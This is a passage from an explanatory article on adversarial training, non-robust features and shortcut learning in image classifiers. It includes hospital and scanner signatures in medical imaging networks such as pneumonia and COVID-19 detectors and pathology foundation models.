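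Mouton and colleagues point out that they tested only artificial corruptions and would like to see tests on independently collected images. Their networks all had the same convolutional design and worked on images of 32 by 32 pixels. They also didn't train any network on corrupted images, though doing so might have narrowed the gap between robust and non-robust features.

### Did corruption erase a signal or expose a false one?

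The collapse on corrupted images shows that most of the non-robust features were fragile, but not that they were misleading. Blur would remove a valid signal, such as a microscopic texture of diseased tissue, as well as a false one, such as a faint trace of the microscope.

The scores fit the idea that the corruptions erased the non-robust features better than the idea that they changed the features' link to the classes, because networks trained only on those features stayed slightly above chance instead of falling below it. MedMNIST-C was unlikely to reverse this link, since it applies the same corruptions to every class. For the same reason, the good result on PneumoniaMNIST doesn't prove that the features come from the disease. The corrupted X-rays are altered copies of the original test images, so they keep any trace of their source that survives the corruption.

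Erasure can't fully explain the ordinary medical networks' poor results, because the adversarially trained networks did much better on the same corrupted images. In the earlier two-cue example, a classifier that lost the invisible trace used the visible cue instead and was right 85% of the time. The ordinary medical networks were much less successful at using visible cues. Either they had learned those cues poorly, or corruption gave the non-robust features arbitrary values that outweighed the visible cues.

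In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with every kind of corruption in their set except one, then tested them on the missing kind. A network trained without Gaussian blur still classified 94.5% of the blurred images correctly, compared with 72.7% for a network trained on clean images. For shot noise, a graininess like that of photographs taken in poor light, the figures were 93.4% and 67.7%. The test was made easier by similar blurs and noises among the remaining corruptions. Still, the corrupted images clearly contained plenty of evidence that the network trained on clean images did not use.

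Comparisons between ordinary and adversarially trained networks are hard to interpret because adversarial training penalises a network for responding to any small change in the pixels, so it should reduce sensitivity to noise whatever features the network uses. Other kinds of training can do the same without reducing accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues tested AutoAugment, a method that alters training images with a varied mixture of transformations, after removing two transformations that resembled the corruptions in the test. AutoAugment doesn't target non-robust features, yet it protected the network against corruption better on average than adversarial training did.

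| CIFAR-10 test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 96.3% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| JPEG compression | 80.1% | 85.4% | 81.4% |
| Changed contrast | 82.3% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Average over 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 81.0% | 86.1% |

### Why adversarial training hurts in fog

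The table also shows that adversarial training made the network worse in fog and at changed contrast. The adversarially trained network already scored nine points lower than the ordinary one on unaltered images. That gap entirely explains its lower score at changed contrast, where its score fell by another 10 points and the ordinary network's fell by 14. In fog, its score fell by 15 points and the ordinary network's by only 6, so adversarial training also made it less robust to fog.

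Yin and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Ford and colleagues, in which adversarial training lowered accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%. Some accounts report these figures for fog instead.

Yin and colleagues propose an explanation based on frequency. Noise has much more of its energy in high frequencies than natural images do, and many blurs also affect high frequencies, while fog and contrast changes mostly affect low ones. If adversarial training makes a network ignore fine detail and depend more on shading, it should help against noise and blur but hurt in fog. To test this, they added noise of a fixed size in chosen frequency bands. The ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one when the noise was only in the lowest frequencies, but it did far worse with high-frequency noise.

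Frequency doesn't explain everything. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same frequency profile as fog, its accuracy in the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the dataset, training method and architecture, so the pattern on CIFAR-10 may not hold everywhere.

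Even the claim that adversarial training helps on average depends on how the average is calculated. Mean accuracy over the 15 corruptions rose from 77.3% to 81.0%. Mean corruption error, a common alternative, divides the network's error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error and averages the ratios. By that measure, the adversarially trained network was about 8% worse than the ordinary one. One cause is brightness, where its error rate was 13%, compared with 5% for the ordinary network. That is a difference of only eight points in accuracy, but it more than doubles the error ratio for that corruption.

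The results for ImageNet are less favourable still. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 networks on nine measures, including accuracy on corrupted images as a fraction of accuracy on clean ones. The average fraction was 0.66 for a group of ordinary networks and 0.62 for 11 adversarially trained counterparts, a difference that was not statistically significant. Given the large gains on MedMNIST, adversarial training seems to protect against some corruptions on some collections of small images, but not against corruption in general.

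### Recognising objects from faint detail

Fine detail in photographs carries information about the objects, so a network may lose accuracy by ignoring it. Yin and colleagues tested how much information it carries by removing all but the highest frequencies from ImageNet's training and test images. The filtered images look almost blank to a person until someone stretches their contrast, but networks still classified more than 50% of the test images correctly, with 1,000 classes to choose from. With only the lowest frequencies left, the images looked like globs of colour, and accuracy was still above 30%.

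This evidence is in one respect more direct than the relabelling experiment, because the high-frequency content was already in the photographs and so could not have come from another network's adversarial perturbations. No visible content pointed to a wrong label, either. Some of the high-frequency content is presumably faint outlines and textures of the objects themselves. But the test images also came from ImageNet, so they would share any traces of resizing or compression that the filter let through.

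High-frequency features and non-robust features also only partly overlap. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations against an ordinary network were spread over all frequencies, and that the network was vulnerable to changes at almost every frequency. They argue that this is why removing fine detail, such as by JPEG compression, fails as a defence against adversarial examples. So the 50% result shows that patterns too faint for people to see can be useful, but not how much of a network's accuracy comes from non-robust features.

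### New shapes and backgrounds

A network that stops using fine detail has to classify images by something else, which may also fail on new data. In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) tested this with an image generator. Changing the generator's early layers alters coarse properties of a picture, such as the shape of a building, and changing its late layers alters fine ones, such as the texture of a brick. For each picture, the researchers searched for the smallest change that made a classifier choose a particular wrong class, and human judges checked that the picture still showed the original object.

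| Classifier | Average change needed, early layers | Average change needed, late layers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 89 | 7.4 |
| EfficientNet, a more accurate ordinary network | 97 | 24 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (L2) | 33 | 141 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained (L∞) | 29 | 102 |

Adversarial training made the classifiers much harder to fool with fine changes and about three times easier to fool with coarse ones. An algorithm chose these changes to cause errors, so the table doesn't show how often such changes occur in real photographs.

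Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, argue that adversarial training can push a network towards misleading cues. They start with a linear model that predicts a number from some core features, which determine the answer, and some spurious features, which are only correlated with it. They prove that the model's average loss under attack is

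loss = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖)²,

where σ is the model's typical error on unperturbed data, ε is the size of the allowed perturbation, θ is the list of weights, and c₁ and c₂ are constants of about 0.80 and 0.36. An attack thus adds a penalty on large weights, and the way to measure the weights depends on how one limits the perturbation.

For example, suppose a core feature and a background feature nearly always have the same value, so a weight of 1 on the core feature predicts about as well as a weight of ½ on each. If the perturbation has an L2 limit, ‖θ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared weights, which is 1 when the model uses only the core feature and √(¼ + ¼) = 0.71 when it uses both. Training against the attack therefore favours using the background feature too, because the attacker then has to divide the perturbation between two features.

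When the limit applies to the change in each value separately (L∞), ‖θ‖ is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 in both cases. The attacker can change every feature by the full limit, so the background offers no advantage unless its feature varies on a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, a weight of ⅓ has the same effect and the penalty falls to a third.

Core and spurious features are harder to separate in real photographs because they share pixels, so Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained ResNets, ten with L2 limits on the perturbations and ten with L∞ limits. One test used ImageNet-9 images in which objects were placed on new backgrounds, from either the same class or a random one. The drop in accuracy from same-class to random backgrounds measures how much a network depends on the background. This drop was larger than in ordinary networks for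 nine of the ten L2 networks, but for only five of the ten L∞ networks. For a ResNet-50 trained against large L2 perturbations, the relative drop was 18.9%, compared with 9.7% after ordinary training.

They found the same difference with Waterbirds, a set of artificial pictures in which 95% of the training images show land birds on land and water birds on water. When the test images broke this rule, all ten L2 networks and six of the ten L∞ networks lost more accuracy than the ordinary network. The evidence is therefore strong for L2 training and weak for L∞ training, the kind Mouton and colleagues used.

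Hesse and colleagues found a much smaller effect. Their score for reliance on the object rather than the background was 0.94 for ordinary networks and 0.93 for adversarially trained ones. The two studies agree on the direction of the effect but not on its size. They could differ partly because they tested different mixes of networks, since the result depends on the kind and size of perturbation used in training.

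Moayeri and colleagues also showed that a spurious cue can make a network more robust to attack. They slightly reddened most CIFAR-10 images of five classes and slightly greened most images of the other five. The more closely colour followed class, the more accurate a network was under attack, as long as the test images were coloured the same way.

### Photographs and drawings from other sources

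ObjectNet tests networks on photographs people took of household objects in their own homes, with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet. Moayeri and colleagues divided each network's accuracy on ObjectNet by its accuracy on ImageNet, and found a lower ratio for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones. The same ratio for artificially corrupted ImageNet images was roughly constant. They attribute the lower ratio on ObjectNet to greater reliance on backgrounds. The unusual viewpoints may also have contributed, since Dunn and colleagues observed sensitivity to changes of shape.

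Hesse and colleagues seem to report the opposite. They conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to new domains, though the difference in out-of-domain scores (0.63 for adversarially trained networks and 0.60 for ordinary ones) was not statistically significant. Their test used artworks, sketches, stylised pictures, outlines and silhouettes, most of which remove or replace the object's texture. Adversarially trained networks rely far more on shape, which helps when texture is missing. ObjectNet keeps the texture and changes the setting and the angle, so the two tests measure different things and both results can be true.

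The out-of-domain score is also relative to a network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. Taori and colleagues, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), explain why this matters. They fitted a curve β that predicts a network's accuracy after a shift from its accuracy before it, using networks without any special training for robustness. They then defined two quantities:

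- Effective robustness is accuracy after the shift minus β(accuracy before the shift).
- Relative robustness is accuracy after the shift minus the accuracy of the same network without the special training.

Suppose an ordinary network scores 80% before a shift and 60% after it, and the curve predicts that a network scoring 70% before the shift will score 48% after it. An adversarially trained network that goes from 70% to 52% has an effective robustness of +4 points, because it scored 4 points above the prediction. Its relative robustness is −8 points, because it still scored 8 points below the ordinary network after the shift. None of the 204 networks in the study had large gains on both measures.

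Multiplying Hesse and colleagues' average scores by average accuracy gives a rough estimate of absolute performance on the unusual pictures. The table includes two other kinds of training, each compared with its own group of ordinary networks. A1 is a long training recipe with heavy augmentation, and the vision-language models are networks trained on images with captions, such as CLIP.

| Networks | Accuracy on ImageNet | Adversarial robustness | Out-of-domain score | Approximate accuracy out of domain |
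|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82% | 0.12 | 0.60 | 49% |
| Adversarially trained | 74% | 0.52 | 0.63 | 47% |
| Ordinary | 79% | 0.12 | 0.52 | 41% |
| A1 recipe | 80% | 0.47 | 0.31 | 25% |
| Ordinary | 81% | 0.18 | 0.56 | 45% |
| Vision-language | 74% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 74% |

The adversarially trained networks were probably no better in absolute terms. The A1 recipe made networks much more robust to attack but much worse on drawings, while vision-language models were the least robust to attack and by far the best on drawings. The vision-language models' training data may include many similar pictures, although Hesse and colleagues found that the models also beat other networks trained on comparably large collections. Across all 326 networks, adversarial robustness did not correlate significantly with the out-of-domain score, so a network's resistance to tiny perturbations is a poor guide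 to how well it will do on images from other sources.

### Does accuracy before a shift predict accuracy after it?

Accuracy on ordinary test images is often a better guide. In *OODRobustBench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied 706 adversarially trained networks and compared their results with those Miller and colleagues reported for ordinary networks in 2021. They used R², the share of the variation in accuracy after a shift that a straight line can explain from accuracy before it. For CIFAR-10.1, R² was 0.99 among ordinary networks and 0.97 among adversarially trained ones. The relation was weaker for some other shifts. For images with Gaussian noise, R² was 0.00 among ordinary networks and 0.84 among adversarially trained ones.

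A strong relation between accuracy before and after a shift counts in favour of non-robust features, because adversarial training usually lowers ordinary accuracy and so tends to lower accuracy after the shift too. But a strong relation means only that networks keep their ranking. They may all have learned the same source trace and lost accuracy together when it disappeared. The result for noise suggests that ordinary networks with equal accuracy can depend on very different fragile features, which noise disrupts to different degrees.

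Robust features also become less useful on new data. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the comparison classified 93.3% of the original test images correctly, and 70.8% when an adversary perturbed them. These figures fell to averages of 76.0% and 44.5% across new image collections and corruptions. Li and colleagues found that networks with the highest robustness on the original images tended to lose the most.

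### New tasks and new recordings

In transfer learning, developers take a network trained on one task and train it further, or train only a new final layer, on labelled examples of another task. Moayeri and colleagues cite 2020 work by Salman and colleagues, which found that adversarially trained ImageNet networks were more accurate on new tasks than ordinary ones, despite being less accurate on ImageNet. This is consistent with the losses on ObjectNet, because the new labels in transfer learning can correct the link between a feature and a class, so the feature only has to carry useful information. Networks tested on ObjectNet get no such correction, so the old link has to hold.

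In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) tested neural networks on a large real-world shift in the data. The training recordings focus on individual birds, while the test recordings come from unattended microphones that pick up whole soundscapes, often with several species calling at once. The devices, places and background noise also differ. The researchers compared networks with and without adversarial training, keeping the other training settings the same. They scored each network by how well it ranked recordings that contain a species above recordings that do not. Adversarial training improved the average score on unperturbed recordings by up to 10.5% relative to ordinary training.

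This is the clearest case here of adversarial training helping after a real change of source, and it conflicts with any general claim that adversarial training harms performance on naturally shifted data. The reason for the gain is less clear. The method also perturbs the network's weights during training, which can improve performance on new data by itself, so the gain need not come from relying less on non-robust features.

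## What have images from different hospitals shown?

Hospitals have different patients, scanners and laboratory methods, so their images come from naturally different environments. Mouton and colleagues altered medical images artificially, but other researchers have tested networks on images from hospitals that supplied none of the training images. Some patterns failed in these tests, but others held up, including a few that doctors had not known existed.

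### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) built the pneumonia network that Geirhos and colleagues use as an example of a shortcut. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, they trained networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, or both. They tested the networks on new X-rays from the same hospitals and on X-rays from Indiana University's hospital network. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a network rates a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

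| Training X-rays | AUC on new X-rays from the same source | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Most of the apparent gain from training a network on both hospitals' X-rays came from a difference in how often those X-rays had a pneumonia label, which was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH. About 92% of the pneumonia cases therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one would correctly order a random pair, one with pneumonia and one without, 73% of the time and tie 25% of the time, for an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule. The rule cannot separate X-rays from the same hospital, and within a single hospital the pooled network's AUC was only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and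 0.733 (NIH), similar to the networks trained on one hospital.

The pooled network still had the highest score of the three at Indiana, although the scores there are uncertain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. So pooling did not appear to make the network worse. The risk was that someone would expect it to reach an AUC of 0.931 at a new hospital.

To check that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, the researchers drew five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases that came from each hospital varied.

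| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

Imbalance in either direction raised the score on images from the training hospitals. Scores at Indiana were lower after unbalanced training, but the margins of error overlap. The evidence that the shortcut also made the network worse is therefore weaker than the evidence that it inflated the test result.

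Neural networks can easily recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Zech and colleagues trained one to do this, and it was right on more than 99.9% of X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai and 95.6% of those from Indiana. Covering the metal tokens that mark left or right would not have been enough to stop the network from identifying the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each classified as NIH with at least 95% confidence. This may overstate how widely the identifying features are spread, because a network's output for one region also depends on the pixels around it.

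The same problem can occur inside one hospital. A network identified whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from inpatient wards or the emergency department without a single error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

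### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. Many had taken positive images from one source and negative images from another, so a network could separate them by any difference between the sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a detector of this kind using 408 positive X-rays from a public collection, many cropped from figures in scientific papers, and negative X-rays from NIH. The detector lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

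They then trained a detector on the Spanish images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positives and negatives came from the same region. It also did well on held-out images but poorly on the other dataset. Simpler networks had the same weakness. The gap in performance remained when the researchers counted only X-rays in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They checked this because the two datasets might have defined the disease differently, since a patient can test positive without visible signs in the lungs.

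DeGrave and colleagues next altered individual X-rays to find out what the detector used. Swapping the left–right markers between a positive and a negative image divided the detector's odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the positive image and multiplied them by about a million for the negative one. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the odds far less. In another negative image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners multiplied the odds by about 700. These examples show that irrelevant details could decide the detector's answer, but they don't show how often this happened.

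Some shortcuts also worked in the new dataset. Networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the body. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both datasets, a detector can use it and still pass an external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their detector's performance came from real signs of disease, since half of it disappeared in the new dataset and part of the rest probably came from shortcuts that also worked there. They did not measure how large that part was.

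A later study, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, looked for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found both in COVIDx, a widely used collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of the three came from the same Spanish project as positive images used by DeGrave and colleagues. Matching sharpness and contrast therefore does not rule out other shortcuts, such as markers and posture.

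### Which tissue patterns survive a change of hospital?

Pathologists diagnose cancer by staining thin slices of tissue and examining them under a microscope. Neural networks trained on scans of these slides can predict properties that pathologists do not normally read from the tissue, such as which genes have mutated. Much of this work relies on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of more than 20,000 slides from many hospitals.

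Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, studied slides from more than 3,000 TCGA patients with six types of cancer. A network identified which hospital had supplied a slide with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. Standard methods of evening out the colours lowered the AUC somewhat, but it stayed above 0.85. A network given only the patients' clinical data averaged 0.623, so recorded differences between patients explain little of how well the first network identified hospitals.

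The researchers then measured how much this signature had inflated other results. Ordinary cross-validation splits the slides into parts, trains a model on all but one, tests it on the remaining part and repeats this for every part. Slides from one hospital usually end up in both the training and test data. Howard and colleagues instead kept each hospital's slides in one part and used an optimisation method to make the predicted property about equally common in every part.

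| Predicted property | AUC, hospitals mixed | AUC, hospitals kept separate |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| RHOA mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| ALK gene fusion, squamous lung cancer | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| Genetic ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Mucinous tumour type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Of 56 properties that networks could predict when hospitals were mixed, 51 became harder to predict and 20 were no longer detectable when hospitals were kept separate. Networks predicted HER2 status in breast cancer, which helps doctors choose a treatment, equally well in both cases. Their predictions of TP53 mutations in breast, lung, and head and neck cancers, and of BRAF mutations in colorectal cancer, worsened little or not at all. Some patterns that doctors do not use therefore reflect more than which hospital an image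 came from.

A drop in this test doesn't always mean that a pattern was false. Some of the mutations are rare, so a few patients can change the score a lot, and the method also discards any real biological link that exists at only one hospital. Howard and colleagues found more direct evidence of false patterns when networks predicted ancestry. The University of Chicago was the only contributor of breast cancer slides whose patients were mostly of African ancestry. Networks more often mistook Chicago's patients of European ancestry for patients of African ancestry when they had trained on slides from the same hospitals as the test slides. The comparison included only three Chicago patients of European ancestry, but a network that recognises the hospital would tend to make this mistake.

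Networks may pick up this signature even when they aren't trained to identify the hospital. In *Biased data, biased AI*, researchers used the internal representations of two networks with the same design to identify which of more than 140 institutions had supplied a slide. Accuracy was 70% with a network trained on ordinary photographs and more than 86% with one trained to classify cancers in TCGA. Hospital-specific features may have helped the second network classify cancers, or the training may simply have taught it to represent slides in more detail.

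### Do pathology foundation models still encode the hospital?

Developers of pathology networks now usually start from a foundation model, a large network that has learned to represent tissue from thousands or millions of slides, typically without labels. They then train a small classifier on its representations. One might have expected more varied training slides to make these models ignore which hospital a slide came from.

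In early 2025, pathology foundation models were still sensitive to differences between medical centres. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten of these models on 2,000 small images of tissue from five types of cancer and five medical centres. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's output identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy and the type of cancer with 83.0% accuracy. With UNI2-h, the figures were 96.0% and 75.4%.

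De Jong and colleagues also measured what makes two images similar in a model's representation. For each image they found the 50 most similar others and calculated

robustness index = (neighbours with the same type of cancer) / (neighbours from the same centre),

adding up the counts over all images. A value above 1 means that cancer type matters more than the centre. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, UNI2-h scored 0.93, and only Virchow2 exceeded 1, with 1.2.

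This information also caused mistakes. De Jong and colleagues classified each image by the cancers of its nearest neighbours, then examined the neighbours that had led to a wrong answer. If the centre had not mattered, about 20% of these neighbours would have come from the same centre as the image. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, used a benchmark called PathoROB to extend the comparison to 20 models and 34 medical centres. Every model was affected, though some much more than others. Choosing a more robust model and correcting its representations afterwards made serious diagnostic errors rarer but did not eliminate them. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a later benchmark for prostate cancer, the 20 models' robustness scores on PathoROB ranged from 0.463 to 0.877,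 and models with more training data tended to score higher (correlation 0.692).

### The same slides on five scanners

Hospitals differ in both equipment and patients, so comparisons between them can't separate the effects of the two. Rescanning the same slides on another machine isolates the scanner's effect, because the tissue and stain stay the same. *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models* (Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) did this with 384 breast cancer slides from one hospital in Stockholm, using five scanners, two of them the same model. It compared 14 networks, almost all of them pathology foundation models.

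In one test, researchers took a slide's representation from one scanner and looked for the most similar slide among those from another. For one example pair of scanners, this found the same slide 81.8% of the time with CONCHv1.5 and only 25.8% with Phikon-v2. Guessing would succeed about 0.3% of the time, so even Phikon-v2's representations kept a good deal of information about the tissue. Nearly every slide matched when both machines were the same scanner model, so the scanners' design mattered far more than differences between individual machines. However, the representations from one foundation model, Virchow, still partly separated the two identical scanners.

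The researchers then trained classifiers on TCGA slides to predict tumour grade and the status of three markers that guide treatment, and tested them on the Stockholm slides. The AUC was mostly similar across scanners. But the AUC depends only on how a network ranks patients, and the probabilities it gave them shifted. Suppose a network gives every tumour a lower chance of being high-grade on one scanner than on another, but ranks the tumours in the same order. If one tumour's probability falls from 55% to 45%, a hospital that acts on anything above 50% would treat that patient differently depending on the scanner. Agreement between the classifiers' decisions across the five scanners ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

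High stability does not by itself make a network useful. By one measure, the most stable network was an ordinary ResNet trained on everyday photographs, but only because its representations of all the slides were nearly alike. The two CONCH models, trained on captioned images, were among the most stable by every measure but were not the best at predicting grade or markers.

Thiringer and colleagues found that larger and newer models were not reliably more stable across scanners. This seems to conflict with PathoROB, where models trained on more data tended to be more robust among the 20 tested, but PathoROB also varied the staining and the patients. More training data may help with those differences but do little about scanners.

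Recent attempts to correct the models suggest that much of the useful information remains when slides come from a different laboratory. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, found that even the best models lost 6–10% in accuracy on slides stained at other institutions. Adding a small number of those slides to the classifier's training data removed much of the loss, which would not have been possible if the new stain had erased the signal. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) describes further training that makes the models themselves less sensitive to stains and scanners. This training raised the average PathoROB index of ten models from 0.72 to 0.87 and also improved their results on other tasks, so the models apparently did not need the traces of stains and scanners to perform well.

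### Signals that persist at new hospitals

Some patterns that people cannot see do work on images from elsewhere, although hospital signatures are a reason to distrust such patterns. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict the race in a patient's records from medical images. Radiologists are not known to be able to do this. The networks remained accurate on images from outside sources. *Potential for racial bias raises concerns for radiology AI*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, gives AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. The researchers tested whether body mass index, breast density or the diseases recorded for each patient explained the result, but none of them did.

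Photographs of the retina, at the back of the eye, contain another such signal. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) reported in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* that a network could recognise a patient's sex, with an AUC of 0.97. The journal version appeared in 2018 and surprised many eye doctors, who had no way of telling a patient's sex from these photographs. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) noted in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result.

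Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a network on photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. According to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, the network had an AUC of 0.93 and was right 86.5% of the time on images from the same source. On photographs from elsewhere it was right 78.6% of the time. Accuracy fell but stayed well above chance, so the network cannot have relied only on features specific to UK Biobank.

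A pattern can hold up across hospitals in one kind of image but not in another. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes networks trained on ultrasound videos of the heart. Their predictions of age and sex carried over to another institution, as expected, since hearts are known to differ by age and sex. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not carry over well. The researchers think the networks predicted race indirectly, from other characteristics that were more common in one group than another.

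### Why persistence does not settle the cause

Testing a network on images from a new hospital reveals that it relies on a trace of equipment, routines or inequalities only if that trace is absent there or occurs with different kinds of patients. Hospitals across a country may share all three, in which case the same trace can help the network predict at every one of them.

Lotter found in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) that the way technicians take and process an X-ray affects which race a network predicts. Adjusting for these settings also made diagnostic networks less likely to miss disease in underserved groups. A network's success at predicting race at new hospitals therefore does not prove that it detects anatomy. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues considered in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*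 (2023) whether the information about race lies in the overall distribution of grey levels rather than in the shapes of bones and organs.

It is less clear how much of the result such settings explain. If hospitals used a portable machine for 60% of patients in one group and 40% in the other, the choice of machine alone would give an AUC of 0.60. A single yes-or-no setting would have to apply to about 95% of one group and 5% of the other to give an AUC of 0.95. A near-perfect score therefore requires either many settings combined or some further difference between the groups, possibly a physical one.

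Information about a patient's sex or race can also affect a network's diagnosis. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied networks that detect disease in skin photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays, with the X-rays drawn from six collections around the world. According to MIT News (2024), the networks whose representations best predicted patients' demographics also had the largest differences in accuracy between groups. This is consistent with the networks using demographics as a shortcut to the diagnosis, though a correlation across networks does not prove it. Yang and colleagues trained networks to treat groups more equally on data from the original hospitals, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to new hospitals. A network may recognise a patient's sex or race equally well at two hospitals even though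 the group's relation to the disease, or how often doctors record the disease in that group, differs between them.

MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* (2024) reports that Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, advises hospitals to train networks on their own data when they have enough. Each network is then used at the hospital where it was trained, but it can still learn shortcuts, as the two departments at Mount Sinai show.

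Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) chose a task for which no medical explanation was plausible. They trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large American study of joint disease, to predict whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, and the networks had some success. Diet can vary with age, sex, region and ethnicity, so any sign of those in an X-ray will give a little information about diet. Hill added, in Healthcare in Europe, that a network could learn to predict the year an X-ray was taken. Predictions like these could also work on new patients, provided those patients came from similar clinics and communities.

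### Turning a hidden signal into a measurement

One way to find the cause is to replace the network's signal with features people can measure. Japanese researchers tried this for sex in retinal photographs in *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*. They measured the angles and paths of blood vessels, the shape and position of the optic disc (where the optic nerve leaves the eye), and the colour of the area around the disc. A simple statistical model identified the sex of young adults from these measurements with an AUC of 0.779. Women tended to have a more oval disc, stronger green and blue tones, and an artery that ran closer to the centre of vision. The networks reached higher AUCs of 0.93 and 0.97, so the measurements probably capture only part of what the networks use, though the comparison is rough because the networks were tested on different groups of people.

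Delavari and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, trained a network to recognise sex in retinal photographs. They then made images that highlighted the areas it relied on, and used these to develop 14 hypotheses about measurable differences between men and women. Nine showed a significant difference in a separate set of photographs. The researchers tested those nine on another new set, where five held up. In men, the blood vessels had a greater total length, more branches and more branching points, and they covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The area around the optic disc was also darker.

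Chance is unlikely to explain the five findings, because each passed two tests. If all 14 hypotheses had been false, and each test had the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the expected number passing both would have been 14 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.035. However, the five findings are not independent, because longer vessels usually have more branches and cover more area. The darker region around the disc has separate support, since the Japanese group had found stronger green and blue tones there in women.

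Delavari and colleagues then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before the lesson, the doctors did no better than chance at identifying a patient's sex, and afterwards they did significantly better. This is a stronger result than a network's accuracy at a new hospital, because other people can now measure the vessels, question how image quality affects the measurement, and look for a biological reason. The network helped people find five real differences, but this doesn't establish that the network relied on them.

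### Signal, link and cause

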